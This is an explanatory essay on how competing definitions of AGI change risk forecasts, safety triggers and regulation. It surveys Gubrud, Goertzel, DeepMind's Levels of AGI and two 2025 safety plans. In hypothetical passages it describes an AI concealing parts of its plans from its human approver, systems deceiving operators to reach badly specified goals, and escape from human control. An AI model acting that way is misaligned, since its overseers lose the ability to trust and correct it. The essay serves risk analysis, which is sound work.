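# Why the definition of artificial general intelligence matters for AI risk analysis and safeguards

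## What AGI has been taken to mean, and where a definition enters a risk analysis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a name for AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at roughly human level or above. Several large AI companies say they intend to build it. Much of the writing on the dangers of AI discusses how likely AGI is by some year, what could go wrong once it exists, and what developers and governments should have in place beforehand. These writers define AGI differently. Some take "a wide range" to mean most paid office work, while others take it to mean everything a person can do. "Human level" may refer to a typical adult or to the best specialist alive. A safety plan written for one such system may therefore fit another badly, and two forecasts of "AGI" may concern different events.

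Writers often confuse AGI with two related terms, superintelligence and general-purpose AI. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. General-purpose AI, a term used in European law, is AI that can perform many different tasks, or that people can adapt to them, whether or not it reaches human level. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a military journal, treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, so its definition of AGI excludes a machine that only matches human ability.

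### From an arms-race paper to a book title

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" seems to be in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote for a nanotechnology conference in November 1997. He worried mainly about molecular manufacturing, meaning tiny machines that build products, and copies of themselves, out of molecules, but he also discussed AI as a technology that could upset the balance between armed states. Gubrud (1997) defined advanced AGI as systems that at least equal the human brain "in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used almost anywhere in "industrial or military operations" where a human mind would otherwise be needed. He did not require such systems to be conscious or to resemble a brain.

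The words about industry and the military matter most to Gubrud's argument. He argues that people, rather than materials or technology, limit how much states can produce and fight. They tire, make mistakes, go home at night and resist being herded into senseless wars. A machine that could replace a human brain anywhere in the process would remove that limit, and a fully automated production system could in principle reproduce itself. Rival states would then each feel pressure to start building weapons first. Gubrud's definition is based on the ability that creates this danger, so a machine that passed every university examination but could not help run a mine or plan a battle would neither meet the definition nor set off the arms race he describes.

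The term spread from a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, which Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing in about 2002. Goertzel (2011) recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that their working title was "Real AI". He thought it too controversial and asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The editors had already considered "strong AI" but disliked it, because the philosopher John Searle had used it for a claim about whether machines have minds, and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unfair label for a chess computer as good as IBM's Deep Blue. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

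When the term AGI was revived, it named a research programme. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasted it with "narrow AI", programs that show intelligence in one specialised area such as chess or medical diagnosis. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the motive was some researchers' feeling that their colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative aimed at everybody else. None of these uses required a sharp boundary between what was AGI and what was not. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for Pennachin and Goertzel's book, already included a system's ability to improve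 its own cognition through self-directed learning, which Gubrud's definition lacks. Wang and Goertzel later counted the precise definition of AGI among the questions that the field had to study.

*What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends this looseness against the complaint that one can't say much about something so ill-defined. It points out that people did useful work on numbers and self-driving cars without precise definitions of either. That seems right for research, but the argument is weaker once a probability, a contract or a law depends on whether a particular system counts as AGI.

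Meanwhile, the usual definition of AGI narrowed. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, and according to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI then dropped physical tasks. They were limited first to cognitive tasks and then to whatever a person can do at a computer connected to the Internet, which brings AGI closer even if no machine improves.

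*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. That averages fewer than two definitions per term, so the count is better evidence of too many terms than of disagreement over what AGI means. The review sorts the definitions by what they focus on: a system's form, the path researchers might take to it, its effects on society, or the particular abilities that make it dangerous.

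The review's account of why people want a definition is more useful for risk analysis. Some want to build the technology and need to agree on the boundaries and long-range goals of a research field. Some want to study its effects on the world. Others want to regulate it and need a category that officials and courts can apply. Legg and Goertzel were naming something to build, while Gubrud was studying effects. A definition that suits one purpose can work badly for another, and the Institute for Law & AI concludes that definitions based on impacts or capabilities usually work better for regulation.

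### The choices inside a definition

Anyone who defines AGI has to settle seven questions, or readers may settle them differently. The first four are which tasks count, which humans the system is compared with, how well and how reliably it must perform, and at what cost. The other three are whether it must be one system or may be many working together, how much autonomy it must have (how far it must pursue a task without a human directing or approving its steps), and whether it is enough that the system could do the work or people must actually be using it.

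Tern is a hypothetical system. Its developer has tested it thoroughly, and nobody disputes the results. The table lists the facts about Tern alongside a lenient and a strict answer to each question.

| Choice | Facts about Tern | Tern qualifies if the definition requires | Tern fails if the definition requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Does all common kinds of desk work; has no body | Work done at a computer | Physical work as well |
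| Human comparison | Matches the typical worker in each occupation | The typical worker's standard | The best specialists' standard |
| Performance and reliability | Reaches the typical worker's standard in 80 of 100 attempts | Success in most attempts | Success in 99 of 100 attempts |
| Cost | Charges $200 for work that a person does for $50 | No particular cost | A cost no higher than the human wage |
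| One system or many | A dispatching program and thirty separately trained models | Any combination of models | A single model |
| Autonomy | Stops about once an hour for a person to approve its next steps | Work under supervision | Weeks of work without approval |
| Potential or actual use | Has passed its tests; has no customers | Demonstrated ability | Wide use in the economy |

Any one strict answer is enough to exclude Tern. Seven choices with two answers each give 2⁷ = 128 possible definitions, and Tern, with the same abilities in every case, is AGI under exactly one of them.

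Published definitions settle some of these choices and leave others open. METR's *AGI*, a brief from an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, collects several. METR itself uses the term for AI that can automate nearly all non-physical work to an expert's standard, including complicated projects that take months. Tern falls short of that definition on the human comparison and probably on autonomy, while the definition leaves cost open. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Tern's hourly approvals are enough to exclude it. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has proposed economic growth of 10% as the mark of AGI. By that measure, Tern's test results don't count until businesses buy it. Google DeepMind researchers proposed grading systems on a scale of levels.

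An operational definition states a test that anyone could use to decide whether a system meets it, and none of these fully does. Nadella's comes closest because statisticians do measure growth, but they would still have to work out how much of it AI had caused. The coffee test is operational but covers almost nothing that people fear. Tests that are easy to run tend to cover only a small part of what AGI is supposed to mean, while broad phrases leave whoever applies them to choose what to test.

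Which choices matter depends on the harm. Cost matters a lot for unemployment, because Tern costs four times the human wage and so will displace hardly anyone. It matters much less when a government wants help with a weapon and will pay. A success rate of 80 in 100 is far too low for surgery, but it may be enough for a hacker who can try again after a failure. A single verdict of AGI or not AGI leaves out these differences, which the risk analysis needs.

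### Misuse, misalignment and structural risk

Three kinds of harm recur in discussions of AGI. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause, as when somebody has Tern write the software for an extortion scheme. Misalignment is when a system knowingly acts against what its developer intended. Tern would be misaligned if it concealed part of its plan from the person who approves its steps because it predicted that the person would refuse. An ordinary spreadsheet mistake would not count as misalignment, however costly. Structural risk is harm that arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and that fixing any one of them would not have prevented. Gubrud's arms race is an example, because the pressure to build first remains even if every machine is obedient and every government prefers peace.

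METR groups the risks slightly differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Malfunction" is the broader term because it can cover simple errors as well as a system working against its developers.

The hourly approval in Tern's design shows why these categories should be kept separate. A person who checks each plan is a real obstacle to a misaligned system, at least while they understand the plans. The same step does nothing against misuse when the checker is the criminal. It may reduce structural risk a little by slowing everything down, until a competitor drops the step to go faster. A definition of AGI that requires high autonomy therefore leads analysts to focus on misalignment and overlook supervised systems used by malicious people.

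### The class of systems under study

A definition first enters a risk analysis when the analyst decides which systems to examine. The best evidence of how analysts do this comes from *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, a review by McLean, Read and colleagues (2021). They followed PRISMA, a set of guidelines for reporting how reviewers searched and why they kept or dropped each article. In August 2020 they searched three academic databases for journal articles that combined a term such as "artificial general intelligence", "artificial superintelligence" or "strong AI" with a word such as "risk" or "safety". They found 136 records, removed 39 duplicates, and rejected 80 articles on title and abstract and 6 more after reading them in full. They then added 5 articles from the bibliographies of the remaining 11, for a total of 16.

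Only three of the 16 articles described what the AGI would do. One surveyed people's attitudes to AGI in 12 professions, in smart homes and in autonomous vehicles. Another dealt with manufacturing, communication and technology. The third specified a malicious AGI, which describes an intention more than a function. The other 13 discussed AGI in general, without stating its abilities, goals or tasks. McLean and colleagues regard this as a significant limitation because most formal methods of risk assessment start from a description of a system's tasks and goals. They also found no consensus on terms and no agreed definition of AGI.

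Their own article has the problem too. Its introduction says AGI is expected to exceed human intelligence in every aspect, while its method section uses the term for non-human agents with at least human-level intelligence. This matters because the introduction traces the risks of AGI to the difficulty of controlling an agent "substantially more intelligent than us". A human-level system might be hard to control for other reasons, such as its speed or the number of copies, but that would need a separate argument.

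The review groups the risks it found under six headings: escape from human control, unsafe goals, unsafe development (mostly through a race to be first), poor ethics and values, inadequate management, and existential risk, meaning danger to humanity as a whole. Deliberate misuse has no heading of its own, although the introduction mentions malevolent groups that might create AGI. This may be because the introduction contrasts AGI, as an autonomous agent, with today's narrow AI, which people use as a tool, and that contrast draws attention away from the people who might misuse AGI.

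Sixteen articles is a small sample, largely because the reviewers excluded conference papers, preprints and books. They acknowledge that computer scientists normally publish new research at conferences. The search also predates the wide use of chatbots built on large language models. The "three of sixteen" figure therefore describes journal articles on AGI risk up to 2020 and provides little evidence about later work.

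The same research group then tried specifying a system first. McLean, King and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Emergent Risks in Advanced AI systems*, analysed an imagined AGI that managed road transport. Salmon, Baber and colleagues, in *When tomorrow comes*, did the same for an uncrewed combat aircraft system and identified five categories of risk. These include goal alignment and superintelligence, as well as two categories that have no heading in the earlier review. One is sub-optimal performance, where the system is not good enough at its job, and the other is enfeeblement, which usually means that people lose skills and judgement by relying on a machine. The designers' guesses about the imagined aircraft still shape the findings, but a critic can see what those guesses were.

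### The date, and estimates that do not compare

A definition also determines which event a forecast is about. Expert surveys that vary the wording get different dates, and people can disagree even when the wording is fixed. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2024 that he and his interviewer would probably not agree on the year AGI had arrived. The larger problem for risk analysis arises when someone combines a forecast date with an estimate of danger. Many people estimate the probability of catastrophe "given AGI", and readers compare these numbers as if they measured the same thing.

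Suppose two analysts estimate the probability of some specified catastrophe by some specified year. Writing P for probability, each of them calculates:

Risk by the date = P(AGI) × P(harm given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(harm given no AGI)

Ada uses a weak definition, one that a system like Tern would meet. She thinks AGI in this sense 90% likely by the date, with a 5% chance of the catastrophe if it arrives and 1% if it does not:

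0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.046

Bruno uses a strong definition, under which AGI must outdo the best specialists and work for months without supervision. He gives that 30% by the date, with a 13% chance of the catastrophe if it arrives and 1% if it does not:

0.3 × 0.13 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.046

Ada and Bruno both put the total risk at 4.6%. But if a newspaper asked each of them for the risk "given AGI", it would print 5% for Ada and 13% for Bruno, and Bruno would look more than twice as worried.

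They may not disagree about anything. Any system that meets the strong definition also meets the weak one, so there are three possible situations at the date: neither definition has been met, only the weak one has, or both have. A single set of beliefs about these situations produces both sets of figures.

| Situation at the date | Probability | Chance of harm | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
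| Strong AGI exists | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| Only weak AGI exists | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Neither exists | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.046 |

Ada counts the top two rows as AGI, and her 5% is the average across those rows, (0.039 + 0.006) / 0.9. Bruno counts only the top row as AGI and puts the middle one under "no AGI". The gap between her 5% and his 13% comes entirely from which rows they count as AGI.

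Two people can also give the same estimate of the risk given AGI and still disagree about the total risk. If Bruno had also reported 5% given AGI and kept his other figures, the newspaper would have reported that he and Ada agreed, even though his total would have been 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.022, less than half of hers.

One response is to compare only total risk by a stated date, which does not depend on anyone's definition of AGI as long as the harm and the date are the same. This makes the estimates comparable, but the total does not show which situations the risk comes from. In the table, about 85% of the risk (0.039 of 0.046) comes from the situation in which strong AGI exists, and someone deciding which systems need the heaviest precautions would want to know that. Bruno's definition makes this clear, but Ada's 5% is an average over situations that are mostly fairly safe. So there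 can be good reasons to prefer one definition for a particular analysis, provided that the analyst describes the system along with the percentage.

### The condition that starts a safeguard

A safeguard is any technical, organisational or legal measure meant to prevent or limit harm from AI. Many safeguards take effect only when a condition is met, and one condition people use is "when AGI is near". The main alternatives are a capability threshold, which is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law requires the safeguard, and a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply.

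Suppose a rule barred anyone from releasing an AGI before outside experts had examined it. If the rule covers systems that work under supervision, it applies to Tern now. If AGI must work for weeks without approval, Tern is exempt, and its developer has a reason to keep the hourly approval even after it has become a formality. If AGI must be a single model, the rule will never cover a system made of thirty models and a dispatcher. People adapt to a legal definition in a way they don't adapt to a forecaster's, so wording that is harmless in a survey can fail in a statute. Legislators can't avoid this problem by covering every definition at once. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University and an early writer on AGI, told Scientific American that such a regulation is simply impossible.

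It is also uncertain how courts would interpret "AGI" as a legal term. The Institute for Law & AI points out that judges in many jurisdictions read a legal term by its widely shared ordinary meaning, which may differ from what specialists had in mind. It is hard to say what the ordinary meaning of "AGI" would be.

A precise number would remove this doubt, but the definition could still be a poor proxy for what lawmakers care about. The Institute for Law & AI calls this "governance misspecification", whether the definition was poor from the start or became so as technology changed. Its example is American export control in the 1990s. Officials wanted to keep powerful computing away from adversaries, and defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Everyone could apply the test, but ordinary computers kept getting faster. Officials raised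 the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective at denying adversaries the computing power they needed.

An AI system may develop a dangerous ability before it becomes generally capable. METR lists scenarios that include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and says that systems short of AGI could also produce them, to a lesser degree. A safeguard that applies only to AGI would not cover those systems, and a stricter definition of AGI would leave more of them uncovered.

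## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Replacing the single threshold for AGI with a scale is one way to cover systems that fall short of it. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, grades AI systems by how well they perform and on how wide a range of tasks, and associates different risks with different grades. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, co-wrote the paper, which the group has since revised.

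### Six principles

Morris and colleagues compared nine existing definitions and concluded that a good one should follow six principles:

1. It should describe what a system can do and ignore how the system does it. Nobody has an agreed test for machine consciousness, and a system's abilities are easier to measure and matter more for its effects.
2. It should require both generality and performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two AI researchers, had argued in 2023 that the best chatbots were already AGI because they could attempt so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth is not enough if the answers are unreliable.
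3. It should cover cognitive tasks and leave out physical ones, where AI lags behind. It should also cover "metacognitive" abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help, because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every use.
4. It should ask what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Otherwise legal or social obstacles could stop a system from counting as AGI without changing its abilities.
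5. It should rest on realistic tasks that people value, for social or artistic reasons as well as economic ones. Tests that a computer can easily score may miss these.
6. It should mark stages on the way to AGI, as the standard levels of driving automation do for cars. Each stage can then have its own tests and its own list of risks.

The fourth principle suits safety work because testers can find a dangerous ability in a closed environment before release. The sixth makes it possible to place rival definitions on one scale. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's version of AGI at the lowest general level, Legg's older definition (a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do) one level up, and the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels above Legg's.

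### The grid

"Levels of AGI" assigns each system a performance level and classifies its scope as narrow or general. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Examples of narrow systems | General systems, as placed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | No AI involved | Calculators | People doing small jobs through Amazon's Mechanical Turk |
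| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

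The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. This standard is demanding for rare skills. If one adult in a hundred reads Sanskrit, a system that reads it as well as the median reader is only competent, although it beats 99.5% of all adults.

Level 4 was first called "Virtuoso" and later renamed "Exceptional", a term taken from Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, which uses that level to set its scope. The company has also published a second definition of the top level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people. That is harder to reach than level 5, because a company or a research institute can do things that no individual can.

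A general system's level depends on its minimum performance across most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that leading chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at the competent level but handled mathematics and factual questions only at the emerging level. They therefore rated the chatbots emerging AGI.

Tern, the imaginary system with thirty models and a dispatching program, would probably count as competent AGI if it can also learn new skills. Its lack of a body or customers, its hourly approvals, and its price don't affect the classification. But Morris and colleagues do not settle whether thirty models can count as one system, or whether 80 successes in 100 attempts is reliable enough.

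The grid also has only two columns. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised it for treating generality as all or nothing and proposed five degrees of generality for AI agents, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests. A system that could do half of all office jobs would fit neither column well but could still put many people out of work.

### Risks at each level

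Morris and colleagues expect the kinds of risk to change as systems reach higher levels. They think harm from systems below expert level, and from narrow systems at any level, will come mostly from malicious or careless use. At expert level they expect structural risks, above all job displacement, as machines become able to replace people in more and more industries. Some earlier risks should shrink at this level because expert-level systems make fewer mistakes.

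"Levels of AGI" places most of the extreme risks, including existential ones, at the exceptional and superhuman levels, because a system that outperforms its operators on a broad range of tasks might deceive them to reach a badly specified goal. It adds that if AI climbs the levels faster than diplomats and regulators can respond, the first country to reach superintelligence might gain a large military advantage.

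"Levels of AGI" presents this as a first sketch and calls for a fuller analysis. I trust the part about misuse more than the part about deception. A system doesn't have to be better than its operators at most things to deceive them. Tern could hide part of a plan from the person who approves its steps if it were better than that person at writing plans, even if it were mediocre at everything else. The link between expert level and job losses is also loose, because the grid doesn't include cost.

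### Autonomy as a separate choice

Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately from the grid, on a second scale that describes how a person and an AI system divide the work.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | AI likely to make it workable | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | The person does everything | None needed | Those that exist already |
| 1, Tool | The person controls the task and automates small parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills |
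| 2, Consultant | The AI does substantial work when a person asks | Expert narrow AI, emerging AGI | Too much trust, targeted manipulation |
| 3, Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI, competent AGI | Attachment to artificial personalities, rapid social change |
| 4, Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does subtasks | Expert AGI | Mass job displacement |
| 5, Agent | The AI works alone | Exceptional AGI, superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

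Greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, in the paper's words, but it does not determine which level people use. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, learners will need to practise, and somebody may have to take the wheel when bad weather stops the sensors from working. Similarly, a developer could build an exceptional AGI and let it act only as a consultant. The choice of autonomy level is therefore itself a safeguard. If Tern's developer removed the hourly approvals, Tern's position on the grid would not change, but the risk of misalignment would rise.

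Under a definition that includes autonomy, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, the same change could make a very capable system count as AGI without adding to its abilities.

The table's weak point is the word "unlock", which refers to the capability at which a way of working is possible or likely to succeed. The table doesn't cover the case where a company in a hurry gives full control to a system that isn't ready for it. "Levels of AGI" also assumes that a level 5 agent can act in line with people's intentions without constant oversight, which is odd because misalignment is one of the two risks it lists for that level.

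Autonomy in particular fields may also arrive earlier than the table suggests. Genewein and colleagues treat human-level AGI as still to come, but they cite an OpenAI report of AI runs that worked autonomously on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The runs found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws and drafted repairs for them. Morris and colleagues partly anticipated this, since they expected a general system's uneven abilities to allow more autonomy on the tasks it does best. But in their table, exceptional AGI is still the lowest level that might support an agent that works alone.

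### Assigning a level

Deciding what level a system has reached in either table takes a good deal of judgement for now, because Morris and colleagues name no set of tasks. They also leave open what share of the tasks a system must pass and whether some of them, such as learning new skills, are compulsory. They write that a system can be assumed, for practical purposes, to have reached a level if it passes the majority of a future benchmark at that level. Shortly afterwards, however, they predict that the required share will be very high, though probably below 100%. A system that met the competent standard on 85 of 100 tasks would be competent AGI under a majority rule but only emerging AGI under a 90% rule.

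"Levels of AGI" does not set the test tasks itself, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do and because people from other organisations and disciplines should help choose them. It proposes a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. This makes sense for research but is awkward for a safeguard, because new tasks could lower a system's level, and cancel a duty that depended on it, even if the system had not changed.

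It is much easier to show that a system has not reached a level than to show that it has, because a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. A developer who wanted to avoid duties attached to AGI could therefore keep producing such examples for years.

"Levels of AGI" leans towards including tests of dangerous abilities, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, because most of these abilities have good uses too. It acknowledges that a public test would also give malicious developers something to train for.

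### A dangerous skill in a low-rated system

A more serious problem is that even with a perfect benchmark, a level can hide one very dangerous ability, because it summarises performance on most tasks. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before it acquires strong ethical reasoning. If such a system designed toxic compounds better than any living chemist but did nearly everything else at the emerging level, it would rate as emerging AGI, the same level as ChatGPT in 2023.

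The risk mapping would correctly point to misuse. But a reader who learned that most extreme risks begin at the exceptional level might badly underestimate how many people the misuse could kill. The mapping combines the source of a harm with its severity, and in this example misuse could cause extreme harm below the exceptional level.

"Levels of AGI" recommends that model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits, report the levels a system reaches on different kinds of task. That seems right, although disclosure alone does not prevent harm. A developer or a law would still have to attach a safeguard to the chemistry entry, and that safeguard would then depend on a capability threshold, not on the overall level.

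Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turn the idea of a mixture into a measurement. An AI system is "jagged" if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. For each task they take the system's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z-scores across all tasks. The calculation cuts off z-scores beyond a limit, such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score can't dominate the result. The worked example uses a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles.

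| Model | z, mathematics | z, visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the scores. The newer model improved on both tasks, and more on the puzzles, so its profile is smoother. The figures are meant only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are far too few to assign either model a level.

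A low index doesn't mean a system is safe, since one that was equally superhuman at everything would score 0. The cut-off also discards information that matters for the chemistry case, because a system 3 standard deviations above the human average gets the same score as one 10 above it. The full profile is therefore more useful for safety than the index, and for dangerous skills it should probably include the raw results.

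The 2026 paper also revises the risk mapping slightly. Morris and colleagues now describe a system's AGI level as a floor of general ability, with spikes of higher ability above it. They still doubt that a system with an emerging floor would have large effects on society, even if it were very good at mathematics, because it would lack the planning or memory to use that skill. They are less sure about a system with a competent floor, because certain spikes might bring social upheaval and risks that they had expected only at higher levels.

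They argue that a complex attack needs reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together, so improving a system's weakest abilities makes each of its strongest ones more dangerous. But they also suggest that a very uneven system may be less likely to escape human control than a more even one, because it might keep needing people to fill its gaps. They present these as hypotheses and call for experiments to test them. I find the second one reassuring about loss of control but not about misuse, because a criminal can fill the gaps too.

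### Later measures, and where recent models stand

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026) is Google DeepMind's main proposal for a successor to the levels, which Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues call a first step. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. They would give a system and people the same private tests under the same conditions, then plot the system's percentile for each faculty. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a psychometric proposal, also uses ten domains.

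This fills some of the gaps left in 2023 and makes other changes. A system must now do well enough on all ten faculties, since Burnell and colleagues regard a shortfall in any one as proof that it can't match human generality. They test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so Tern's thirty models would count as one system. The comparison group used to be people who have the skill being tested, and is now a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. On a Sanskrit test, the system rated competent under the 2023 scheme might now stand near the 99th percentile, so percentiles from the two schemes are not interchangeable.

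Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave out a system's propensities, or what it tends to do rather than what it can do. This exposes a weakness in the chemistry example, because a system might reason about ethics extremely well and still help a poisoner. A high score for ethical reasoning would therefore be poor evidence that its knowledge of chemistry was safe.

The tests are still being developed. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a $200,000 public competition to design them for the five faculties with the largest gaps, including learning and metacognition. According to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (Eros Innovation, 2026), a press release from the winners' company, one of the four grand prizes went to a test of whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure. An agent that works alone would need this ability in order to know when to consult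 a person.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind launched a reliability test of 544 prompts, introduced in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026). It checks whether a model answers simple, everyday questions correctly every time, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). With an 80% chance of success on each attempt, Tern would get the same task right five times in a row only about a third of the time if its attempts are independent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), which an average score would not show.

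None of this work places a recent model on the 2023 grid. The revised levels paper still rates the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging", the jaggedness paper gives no model an overall level, and the profiles in Burnell and colleagues' paper describe three hypothetical systems. Google DeepMind does not seem to have published a level for any model from 2025 or 2026.

Google DeepMind's leaders have said that AGI had not arrived. Legg, interviewed in December 2025 for the company's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, as reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. By this he means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, which is close to the older definition of his that Morris and colleagues matched to competent AGI.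 His test is stricter than theirs. The system must pass all the typical tasks, and then teams with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in February 2026 that AGI was five to eight years away, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). He sounds more cautious than Legg, but by AGI he means a system creative enough to come up with the right scientific questions and hypotheses. Legg reserves that kind of achievement for "full AGI", which he expects three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI came in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, the same period Hassabis predicts.

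## Two safety plans: one powerful system, or a network of agents

Google DeepMind researchers published two AGI safety plans in 2025, based on different pictures of AGI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., April 2025) plans for systems at level 4 of the company's scale, which do at least as well as 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., December 2025) argues that general ability may first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which is general on its own. An agent here is an AI program that can take actions, such as searching the web or running code.

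### A plan for systems at level 4

Shah and colleagues deal only with severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They don't set an exact threshold, but a fatal self-driving car crash is below it, because human drivers cause such crashes all the time, and human extinction is above it. They leave the cases in between for society to judge. For most risks, they think developers should release a technology in stages and fix problems as they appear. That doesn't work if the first incident could be a catastrophe, so developers have to prepare before the evidence is clear, and some of that preparation may turn out to be useless.

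Shah and colleagues use level 4 to indicate how far ahead they are planning. Different harms require different abilities, so they say they can't name one level at which severe risks begin, and they offer level 4 as an illustration. Reaching level 4 triggers no safeguard, and protections against misuse depend instead on capability thresholds. Testers measure a specific skill, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and the developer adds protections if the model could give attackers serious help. Such thresholds could trigger protections for a model that is skilled at designing toxic compounds but rates only as emerging AGI.

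The plan covers chatbots, reasoning systems, agents, and systems that develop ideas people can't easily follow. It also covers some recursive improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Shah and colleagues expect this research to resemble human research. They defer the risks of a system that edits its own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

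They also left goal drift for later. A system might learn so much while working on a task that its basic concepts change, and its goals change with them. The results of its training might then no longer hold. Shah and colleagues judged that the systems of early 2025 learned far too little on the job for this to happen. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, as a test of this ability to learn. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version. That score doesn't show that a system's goals can drift, but it weakens the case for waiting. Shah and colleagues had asked developers to keep monitoring this ability so that they would notice when the risk became plausible.

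Finally, Shah and colleagues defer any new dangers that superintelligence would bring. They expect it to have abilities that nobody has thought of yet, so nobody can design the necessary safeguards yet. They hope that AI systems will be doing much of the safety research by then, with each generation helping to align the next. This works only if the early systems are aligned. A developer may be able to stop a misaligned system from causing a disaster, but can't make it try its best at research that people find hard to check.

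### What the plan assumes

Shah and colleagues base these choices on four background assumptions.

| Assumption | What they expect | What follows for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| No human ceiling | AI ability will not stop at the human level | People can't supervise the strongest systems alone, so AI has to help check AI |
| Uncertain timelines | Powerful AI may plausibly arrive by 2030 | Developers need safeguards that they can quickly add to current methods |
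| Acceleration | AI that does research may speed up its own development | People may have little time to react, so AI may have to do safety research too |
| Approximate continuity | Ability will not leap ahead while computing power and research effort grow gradually | Developers can test the plan on each generation and leave distant abilities for later |

The main text adds a fifth, that developers will keep building the most advanced AI with today's methods, which combine learning and search on a very large scale. Shah and colleagues say they would have to rethink the plan fundamentally if some other method replaced these.

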